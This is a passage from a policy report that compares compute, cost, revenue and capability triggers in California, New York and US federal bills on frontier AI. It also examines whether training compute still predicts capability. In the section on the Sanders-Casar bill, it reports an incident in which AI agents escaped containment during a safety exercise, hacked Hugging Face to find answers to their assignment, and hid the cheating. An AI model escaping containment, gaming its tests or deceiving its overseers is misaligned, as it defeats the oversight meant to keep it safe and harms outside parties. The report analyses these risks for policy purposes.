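The best reply to the objection is to use the two measures at different times. A company would need permission to start a training run above a compute limit. That permission could cover only part of the run, with tests at a set point before the company could continue. The company would need further test results before using the model internally, and again before releasing it. The regulator would rely on compute only until it had better evidence. This answers the objection fairly well for use and release,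 but much less well for the decision to let the run begin, because the regulator then has only forecasts of capability.

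## Compute, cost and equivalent capability in California and New York bills

Since early 2024, legislators in California and New York have tried several of these combinations as triggers in bills on frontier models. California's first definition covered models with either high compute or high capability. By March 2026 both states had settled on a plain compute limit, with heavier duties for developers that have high revenue. No version banned every model above the limit, but one bill from each state would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed too great a risk. Drafts of the California bill would also have prohibited training such models.

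### SB 1047's equivalent-capability clause

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes the version that the California Senate passed in May, which covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That version also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to do as well on common benchmarks of general performance as a 2024 model above that limit. This second provision is an equivalent-capability clause, which extends a compute limit to models that fall below it but perform as well as models above it.

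The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* summarises an earlier draft, in which the clause required "similar performance capabilities" and named no year. Adding the year fixed the level, so a model that met the 2024 standard would still have met it in 2030, whereas the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities shifts over time. The phrase "reasonably be expected" also let developers apply the clause before training, by forecasting a model's performance.

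The forecast would have been hard to make in 2024 because the model it referred to did not exist. The most advanced models of the time used roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). A developer would have had to estimate the scores of a model using about ten times the compute of any yet built and judge whether its own model would match them. The clause also tied expected performance to the quantity of compute, so a developer whose small model did well because of better data or distillation could have argued that nobody would expect such results from so little compute.

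The clause was meant to keep the bill from missing capable models as training methods improved. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year, by 2027 a developer could match the 2024 standard with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, at a cost of roughly 2.6 million dollars at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. A limit of 10^26 operations alone would not cover that model.

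According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics feared that the equivalent-capability clause would, over time, extend the bill to smaller models with similar general capability. Wiener responded in June by deleting the clause and adding a cost condition.

Transformer later defended clauses like this one as "a bit of a fudge" that a fast-moving industry sometimes makes necessary. Transformer would use such a clause only to choose which models to test, so a company covered unnecessarily would lose no more than the price of the tests. But it also warned that testing every new model would ruin many start-ups, and it wanted the compute threshold to rise slowly so that only the largest developers had to comply. A clause fixed at the 2024 level would instead have covered more small companies every year. The critics were right about which companies the clause would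 cover, but whether that was a fault depends on whether models at the 2024 level are dangerous, which a benchmark of general performance cannot establish.

### From "or equivalent" to "and costly"

The final bill, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers were to calculate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training.

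As *Legal Considerations* explains, the cost floor had the opposite effect from the equivalent-capability clause. Because that clause was an alternative to the compute limit, the bill could also cover capable models trained with little compute. The cost floor was an additional condition, which excluded models that used a great deal of compute but had become cheap to train.

We can see the effect by turning the cost floor into an amount of compute. Let C be the number of operations in a training run and c the price of one operation. The bill covered the model when C exceeded 10^26 and c × C exceeded 100 million dollars, which is the same as

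C > the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million ÷ c).

*Legal Considerations* assumed that a run of 10^26 operations cost more than 100 million dollars in 2024. If so, the bill's dollar floor made no difference at first. Other estimates were lower. Heim and Koessler's was about 70 million, and Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, cites a range of 70 to 100 million from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. At 70 million, the bill's real limit was already about 1.4 × 10^26. If computing prices fell by half, the limit would rise to about 2.9 × 10^26, and if they fell to a tenth, to 1.4 × 10^27, without anyone having to decide that larger models had become safe. The bill also raised the dollar figure with inflation, which would have raised the limit slightly more.

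The $100 million cost floor also weakened the bill's provision for updates. The Assembly committee wanted an agency to be able to raise or lower the compute figure from 2027, because a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of serious harm, or models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless. The agency could exempt more models by raising the figure, but it had no power over the cost floor, so lowering the figure below what $100 million would buy would have changed nothing. The committee recognised that the legislature might have to act again if dangerous models became cheaper than that.

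The cost floor gave small companies certainty in return. The committee reassured them that the bill affected only models costing more than 100 million dollars to train, and that only new legislation could change this. Developers with smaller budgets didn't need to run a benchmark or estimate how their models compared with a hypothetical one.

Under a separate provision, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above 10 million dollars, became the developer of a new covered model. The committee had pointed out in June that this left the original developer responsible for copies that others had heavily altered. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI told its customers that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples. The committee estimated those examples at roughly 200,000 tokens,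 which is one for every 65 million used to train GPT-4.

Legislators added the $10 million floor after the committee's analysis, and it may have opened a gap. Under the final text, a fine-tuned copy counted as a "derivative" of the original only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove its safeguards was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the original.

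### SB 1047's bars on training and release

The bill required a developer to protect a covered model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol before training it. Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least 500 million dollars of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did things that would be crimes if a human did them. The bill prohibited such use or release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm.

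SB 1047 used a rule to decide which models it covered and a standard, "unreasonable risk", to decide which releases it prohibited. Because the standard was based on risk, not capability alone, a company could have released a model with a dangerous ability if its safeguards reduced the risk enough. The prohibition applied only to models above the compute limit, so the bill would not have prevented a developer from releasing an equally risky model trained with half that much compute.

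An earlier version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dated June 5, would also have barred developers from starting to train a covered model if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. The ban would have depended on a forecast of what the finished model could do.

In the same version of the bill, high compute created a presumption of danger that a developer could rebut by claiming a "limited duty exemption", which freed it from most of the bill's duties. To claim the exemption, the developer had to give reasonable assurance that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. It could do this before training, if the model would be no more capable in general than a smaller model that plainly lacked such capabilities, or after training,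 on the basis of tests.

The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22" because, in its reading, a developer had to know what a model could do before training it, but could find that out only by training it. The Chamber was right about the timing but overstated the problem, because a developer without an exemption could still train a model if it took the required precautions and the remaining risk was not unreasonable.

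The Assembly committee removed the exemption. It reasoned that the bill treated models above a certain size as inherently risky, so exempting some of them made little sense. It also worried that the word "refrain" might only require developers to try not to release dangerous models, so it replaced the word with a clear prohibition. In the final bill, that prohibition applied to use and release but not to training, where developers only had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

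### SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he questioned whether regulation should depend on cost and computation. A year later, on September 29, 2025, he signed SB 53, which depends on computation and revenue. The two decisions are easier to reconcile because SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not bar developers from releasing risky models.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so even a very large protein-folding program would probably fall outside the law. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning,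 its model crosses the limit during reinforcement learning. Counting later training partly addresses the complaint that compute limits overlook reasoning models, but the total still excludes the computation a finished model uses for each answer.

Because this count includes the original training run, anyone who lightly modified a very large downloadable model could have become a frontier developer. The law avoids this by defining a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the limit. The words "intends to use" also cover a company that has only begun a large run. A distilled model, meaning a small model trained on a frontier model's answers, normally stays outside the law because the definition does not mention the compute that went into the larger model.

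All frontier developers must publish basic information about each model they release and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. A developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

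The framework must describe the thresholds at which the company thinks a model's capabilities could become catastrophic. SB 53 contains capability triggers, but each company writes its own. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model above some capability level and then releases one, it breaks the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. The state therefore could not use it to fine a start-up without revenue for failing to report an incident, even if the start-up had trained the largest model in the world.

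The revenue test took its final form late, when legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this among the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They also excluded foundation models below the compute limit and removed the Attorney General's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covers.

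In place of that power, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These considerations favour compute and revenue over capability tests. The department must aim to keep the definition on frontier models, which, as with the EU's moving level, is different from keeping it on dangerous models. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and require another law.

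### New York's RAISE Act

As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, started from SB 1047's final definition and covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above 100 million dollars. Unlike California's bills, it also covered any model made by distilling one of those. A developer about to qualify for the first time had to publish a safety protocol before training.

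The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 no longer included that duty, and its distillation clause applied only to models that cost more than 5 million dollars to train. The New York State Senate's revised text defines distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The bill therefore kept an equivalent-capability test, but only for models distilled from a covered model. This answers part of the critics' objection to California's clause, because the law would not cover a start-up that reached the same performance independently.

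The distillation limb had limited reach because the act imposed duties only on a "large developer", meaning one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than 100 million dollars in total on compute for training such models. If a leading company released a smaller version of its main model, the act still applied, provided the smaller version cost more than 5 million dollars. But a start-up that spent 6 million dollars distilling a rival's model, and had trained no other frontier model, would have had no duties, even though its model was a frontier model under the act. The limb also did not cover a model distilled from another distilled model, because the larger model had to meet the compute and cost conditions itself.

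The June text also counted only the cost of the "final training run". This excluded failed experiments, but companies could dispute when a run began. A company that trained a model in two stages costing 80 million dollars each could claim that only the second was final, so the model fell below the cost threshold.

The act's main prohibition was close to SB 1047's. A large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing what would be a serious crime if a person did it. Deployment included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Fines could reach $10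 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to amend it. She objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the statute she signed still used compute costs to define which developers it covered. Under its original wording, the act took effect on March 19, 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, moving the start date to January 1, 2027, so the bar on risky deployment was nominally in force for about a week.

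The amended act, in the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026), repeats California's definition almost word for word, including the rule on later training and the revenue test of 500 million dollars. It drops the cost floor, the distillation clause and the bar on unreasonable risk. Because the test is now based on revenue, a start-up that has spent more than 100 million dollars on training but sells nothing has only the lighter duties, instead of the full set it had under the old text.

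New York added one prohibition of its own, which forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This has the form of a default ban and, unlike the earlier bar, covers development. But the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the company does not have to show that anything is safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. A legislature that wanted a licensing system could keep this structure and require a safety case instead of contact details.

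### Two models under five definitions

The next table lists the criteria in each version. The last column gives the main prohibition and omits duties to report and take precautions.

| Version | Compute | Cost or revenue | Capability or distillation | Main prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Above 10^26 | None | Alternative: performance expected to equal a 2024 model above 10^26 | Developers must "refrain" from training or release at unreasonable risk |
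| SB 1047, final | Above 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Also above $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | None | No use or release at unreasonable risk |
| SB 53, 2025 | Above 10^26, including later training | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | None | None |
| RAISE Act, passed June and signed December 2025 | Above 10^26 | Model above $100 million; developer's total above $100 million | Alternative: distilled from a covered model for more than $5 million | No use or release at unreasonable risk |
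| RAISE Act, amended 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | None | No development or operation without a disclosure statement |

The following two models are hypothetical, with training costs based on Heim and Koessler's 2024 rates. A start-up with $20 million in revenue trains the first with 2 × 10^25 operations, for $14 million. It performs as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have, and it can help a novice make a biological weapon. A company with $2 billion in revenue trains the second with 2 × 10^26 operations, for $140 million. Its new design works poorly, and the model has no dangerous abilities.

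| Version | Cheap, highly capable model | Costly, unremarkable model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Covered through the equivalent-capability clause | Covered, but exempt once tests rule out hazardous capabilities |
| SB 1047, final | Not covered | Covered; lawful to release after assessment |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Covered, with the heavier duties |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Not covered; if distilled from a covered model, a "frontier model" whose developer has no duties | Covered; lawful to release with a protocol and safeguards |
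| RAISE Act, 2026 | Not covered | Covered, with the heavier duties |

Only the May 2024 version classifies both models correctly, and only if the start-up recognises before training how capable its model will be. Every later version covers the harmless model but not the dangerous one. The cost floor does not exempt the harmless model, because training it is too expensive. A model of the same size would be exempt only if prices fell enough to bring the training run below 100 million dollars, and SB 53 would still cover it.

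Covering the harmless model does little damage under any of these bills, since its developer can still release it, but missing the dangerous one is more serious. SB 1047's prohibition on release was meant for models like the dangerous one, but after June 2024 it could not apply to a model that cost 14 million dollars to train. A ban that used the later definitions would also miss this model.

Restoring the May clause would not be enough to fix this, because the clause measured general performance. Many ordinary commercial models have probably passed the 2024 level by now, so a ban that used the clause unchanged would outlaw them along with the start-up's model. A ban could still use a fixed level as an alternative to the compute limit, as the clause did, but it would need to define that level by a dangerous ability.

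## What bills in the US Congress would ban or block, and on what test

The laws California and New York eventually passed mostly require developers to publish and report information. In Congress, the most restrictive bill of 2026 would ban some AI systems, and it uses a different test for each of its restrictions. Other federal proposals rely more on overseeing the companies that build powerful models.

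### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on September 23, 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems that show certain warning signs, and temporarily pause advanced AI, with a licensing system later replacing the pause.

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first test is narrower than the one in Sanders and Casar's early September summary, which covered systems that match or exceed human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks.

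Whether a system beats people at "most" tasks depends on how the tasks are divided. Suppose a court uses a list of 100 kinds of office work, 40 of them in software, and a model beats people at all the software tasks and 5 others. That is 45 out of 100, so the model is legal. If an expert witness splits each software task into two, the same model beats people at 85 out of 140, or 61%, and is illegal. The court would also need to know whether to compare the model with an average person or a specialist.

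According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines the advanced AI covered by the pause as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure, but only to presume that a model poses systemic risk. The pause would stop development, including training runs that cost as little as 7 million dollars at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

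After the pause, advanced AI would in effect be banned by default, because a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, and that a new board would give the department scientific and technical advice.

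The bill's ban on systems that show warning signs of superintelligence would apply before any system became superintelligent. In the magazine Reason in November 2026, Del Schlangen explains that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and internal use counts as deployment. The first is the ability to automate AI research and development or "greatly accelerate" it. Another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call mentions systems deceiving humans, modifying their own functions, and giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

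### The sponsors' reasons

Sanders compares AI companies to drivers racing towards a cliff and concludes that the right response is to brake, as MIRI does from a similar comparison. Roll Call reports that he called it "fairly insane" that the industry doesn't know where AI may go next, and that he feared a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. The September 3 announcement also cited the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide the cheating.

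That incident shows that a system can do damage during testing, which supports the bill's rules on development and internal use. It also involved hacking and deception, which are both on the bill's list of precursors. But it is weak evidence of how close anyone is to a system that beats people at most tasks.

Casar argues that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would instead have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams. It was announced on the same day as the bill Casar backs.

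Several employees of AI companies support the ban. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, who said superintelligence could "either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. The advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but did not endorse the bill, because it wants "a more measured approach". According to Casar, some people in the technology industry and elsewhere object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Under the bill, the new department would work with the State Department on such an agreement, but the pause would not depend on reaching one.

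### Would the bill outlaw today's AI?

Schlangen's main objection is that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Part of the evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, who state in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. If that is true, and one trait is enough to trigger the ban, leading companies would be violating it with their current models.

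A press release can't settle what a statute means, so the objection has to rest on the wording of the traits. The bill refers to automating "the process" of AI research, which a court could take to mean the whole process, from choosing questions to training the next model, without people. On that reading, a model that writes code and runs experiments but still only helps researchers would have to "greatly accelerate" their work to fall under the ban.

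Schlangen cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. If the rate rose from 1 to 2 and AI use caused more than half of the increase, the rate without it would have been below 1.5, so AI made progress at least a third faster. Reasonable judges could disagree about whether that counts as "greatly". The estimate also describes a whole company using several models, whereas the ban applies to an individual system.

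The objection is stronger for the other traits. OpenAI's Astra, which reached the company's highest level of cyber danger, almost certainly has the hacking trait. The deception trait is even easier to meet if the bill treats it as a simple ability, because an ordinary chatbot can write a convincing lie on request. A developer could reply that a trait counts only if it "could lead to" superintelligence, and that lying on request does not meet that condition. But "could" is a weak condition, and a court may decide that the legislature settled the question by listing the trait.

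The best reason to read the traits narrowly is that the bill expects the department to grant charters for building advanced AI after the pause. If every advanced system had a forbidden trait, the department would have nothing to approve, and courts generally avoid interpretations that make part of a law pointless. Casar has also said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. On a broad reading, though, the pause would effectively be permanent for systems like today's best.

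Schlangen is therefore right that the wording, taken literally, covers some current systems, although a court might read it more narrowly. That breadth would be a reason to vote for the bill for supporters who think those systems are already too dangerous. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to ban only superintelligence, because the precursor list would cover much more than the definition it is meant to protect.

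The penalties make the uncertainty expensive. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and Schlangen points out that criminal liability extends to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. A developer whose last model sped up research would find it hard to deny knowing that the next one might do so too. The ban on possession could also affect people who develop nothing, such as someone who has downloaded a capable model. (Vague criminal laws also face constitutional limits.)

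Schlangen also objects that the bill punishes developers for what a system could do instead of harm it has done. That objection applies to every capability trigger. Waiting for harm makes sense when courts can award victims damages afterwards, but the sponsors are worried about disasters after which nobody could pay or collect damages.

### The FRONTIER Act and the draft it came from

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reported that it was 269 pages long and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Its first title covers frontier AI governance, and much of the rest covers other subjects. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists several existing bills that the draft incorporates,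 including one on resources for evaluating and documenting models.

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with two more sponsors from each party. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as developed within the framework of the larger draft. The bill is the clearest guide to the triggers the two sponsors want.

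The FRONTIER Act uses compute to determine which models it covers. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) puts the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, which the government could adjust by rule. An under secretary of commerce would write the rules and evaluate incident reports. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill with the same threshold, but the Secretary of Energy could only propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

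A developer's duties then depend on its size. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) places a company in the large tier if it has gross revenues above 50 million dollars and at least 1 billion dollars of qualifying spending. The figures for the very large tier are 5 billion and 10 billion. Because the bill counts spending, it covers some companies that face only light requirements under California's SB 53. A start-up with 60 million dollars in revenue and 2 billion in qualifying spending would be a large developer under the federal bill but far below California's revenue threshold of 500 million.

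The bill would require large developers to publish and follow a framework covering catastrophic risk thresholds, security and deployment decisions. The largest would also have to hire licensed outside organisations to check their governance and safeguards. As under SB 53, a company that released a model in breach of its own framework would be breaking the law. Unlike SB 53, the bill would have the under secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks, and how much it could prevent depends heavily on those requirements. A required, stated limit on help with biological weapons would be close to a capability trigger, but if companies only had to have some thresholds, they would still choose where to set them.

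The frameworks have to address catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage, in one incident. The harm must involve the model giving help with a weapon when that help was not otherwise publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

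The FRONTIER Act's definition is based on risk, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill is based on traits. Under that bill, a model that deceives its testers has a precursor trait even if it does no damage. The FRONTIER Act counts a model's escape from control as a catastrophic risk only if the escape could foreseeably contribute to damage on the required scale. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify as a warning about such a risk only if someone could show a plausible route from that kind of behaviour to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

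### Blocking a model in court

A Senate draft would let the government block models. Anthropic's own draft bill, which the company had been circulating confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on October 16, 2026, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators work without a licence, while the FRONTIER Act would require outside verifiers to have one.

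The word "imminent" could matter more than "catastrophic". Suppose a model gives attackers a 5% chance each year of causing a biological disaster. Over ten years the chance is about 40%, which few governments would accept. But the chance in any one month is about 0.4%, so a company's lawyers could argue that the risk is serious without being imminent. The test works better for a model that is already attacking a power grid, or one whose developer plans to release it next week with no safeguards.

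Anthropic's draft also puts the burden of proof on the government, so a model stays legal when the evidence is unclear. That protects companies from a hostile or mistaken agency, and a judge may be more independent than an official whose president has promised to win an AI race. But the government would have to prove its case quickly, while knowing less about the model than the company does.

### Where the bills use numbers and where they use judgement

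The table compares these proposals and a bill that Sanders introduced earlier in 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. Its trigger is physical, and a U.S. Senate draft (2026) defines an AI data centre by its buildings, equipment and other fixed items such as server racks.

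| Proposal | What it covers | What it forbids | Who decides | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: permanent ban | Systems that beat people in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Development and deployment | A court, if prosecutors bring a case | Every stage |
| Same bill: precursor ban | Systems with any of six listed traits | Development, possession, funding and deployment | A court, if prosecutors bring a case | Every stage, including internal use |
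| Same bill: pause | Systems trained on 10^25 or more operations | Development | Nobody has to decide for it to start; it ends when the new department is ready | Training |
| Same bill: after the pause | Advanced AI | Building or selling without a charter; public deployment without approval | The new department | Before development and before public deployment |
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for larger developers | Breaching the developer's own framework | The developer, within the under secretary's minimum requirements | Mainly deployment |
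| Anthropic's draft | A model shown to pose an imminent catastrophic risk | Whatever the court blocks | A court, on the government's evidence | Once the risk is imminent |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | New AI data centres, defined physically | Construction | Congress ends it by passing safeguards | Before training |

These bills use compute to decide which models get attention or what must stop temporarily, but none uses it for a permanent ban. The superintelligence ban relies on a compute threshold only until there is a department that can make decisions, much as Biden's 2023 order used 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department could write better conditions. A compute threshold suits this temporary role because it can take effect the day a law passes, while a capability test needs testers and a charter needs an agency to grant it.

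Nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet, so preventing superintelligence would depend mostly on the charter system, which would let the department reject a plan before training. If charters are required only above 10^25 operations, a developer of a small distilled model would never have to submit a plan. The criminal ban would still apply, but prosecutors would learn of the offence only after the developer had built the system.

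The proposals also differ in what happens when the government does nothing. If Congress created the Department of Artificial Intelligence but refused to fund its staff, the pause would continue indefinitely. Under Anthropic's draft, a government with no staff could not prove its case in court, so every model would stay legal. This difference may affect developers more than the exact thresholds in either bill.

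These proposals can be compared using the same two hypothetical models as the state laws: the start-up's dangerous model, which took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and the larger company's harmless one, which took 2 × 10^26. The Sanders and Casar pause would stop both. After the pause, the precursor ban would still forbid the dangerous model, but the department could approve the harmless one. The FRONTIER Act's 10^26 threshold would miss the dangerous model and cover the harmless one, whose developer could still release it in line with its own framework. Anthropic's draft would never block the harmless model, and would block the dangerous one only if the government learned about it in time and proved that disaster was near.

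### Status in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Cappelletti reported when the superintelligence ban was introduced that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action in early September. The Great American AI Act is still a discussion draft. Anthropic's bill is also a draft, and the company has called its wording on overriding state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The data centre moratorium went to the Senate Commerce Committee in March.

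The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again. Casar is already considering a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and said in an interview released on November 11 that it could attract some Republican support. Casar cited the September bill to explain how this might work, but according to Schlangen, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A skinny bill would have to specify how much of the research AI may do before the work counts as AI improving itself rather than people using AI, and neither a compute limit nor a test of a single model can measure that.

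## How well training compute tracks dangerous capability

Nearly every law and bill on frontier AI uses a compute limit of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Both numbers date from late 2023, and people now disagree about whether any fixed number still separates dangerous models from the rest. Critics point out that developers need less compute every year to reach a given ability. Defenders reply that the largest training runs still tend to produce the most capable models. They think the limit may be too high, but that compute is still the right thing to limit.

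### Why compute predicted capability

The defenders' case starts from scaling laws. Researchers trained families of models that differed only in their size and the amount of text they learned from, and found that loss fell along a smooth curve:

L = E + a × C^(−b)

C is training compute, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit the constants a and b to their results. If b is 0.15, for example, ten times as much compute removes about 29% of the loss above E. For a given training recipe, the amount of compute determines the loss, so a limit on compute also limits how well a model can predict text and, more loosely, what it can do.

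The constants hold only for that training recipe. With a recipe six times as efficient, 10^25 operations produce the same result as 6 × 10^25 would with the old one.

### What loosens the link

Much of the growth in efficiency comes from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of them and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 44 over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. The experiment used very small runs of up to 10^19 operations and covered only pretraining.

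Reinforcement learning changes how much capability a model gains from each training operation. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came at about the time companies began using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. SB 53 counts the operations used in reinforcement learning, but they would add little to the total if a modest amount of this training can make an ordinary model dangerous.

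Distillation lets a small model inherit ability that another model's training paid for. Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters and learned from about 10 trillion tokens, many of which larger models had written. Its training took roughly 8 × 10^23 operations. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released five months earlier, took about 45 times as many. Epoch AI scores Phi-4 at 131 and the Llama model at 128, with overlapping margins of error, so the two are about equal. (Training on textbook-like material may help a model more on benchmarks than in ordinary use.)

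A ban on training large models would deal with distillation better than a reporting rule does, because developers could distil small models only from large ones that already exist.

Finally, a model's ability depends on how much computation its user devotes to each task. Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this effect. Some models improve with extra computation only up to the most they used on any one task during training. Others keep improving beyond that point, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation and considers a more recent development. A lawful model of this second kind might become dangerous if someone can afford to run it for long enough. Tillman expects the effect to grow and to make testing for dangerous abilities much harder, so a capability trigger would have this problem too. Aguirre's separate limit on running speed is one response,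 though it would have to be low enough to stop users who are willing to wait a long time as well as those with a lot of money.

### How fast the required compute falls

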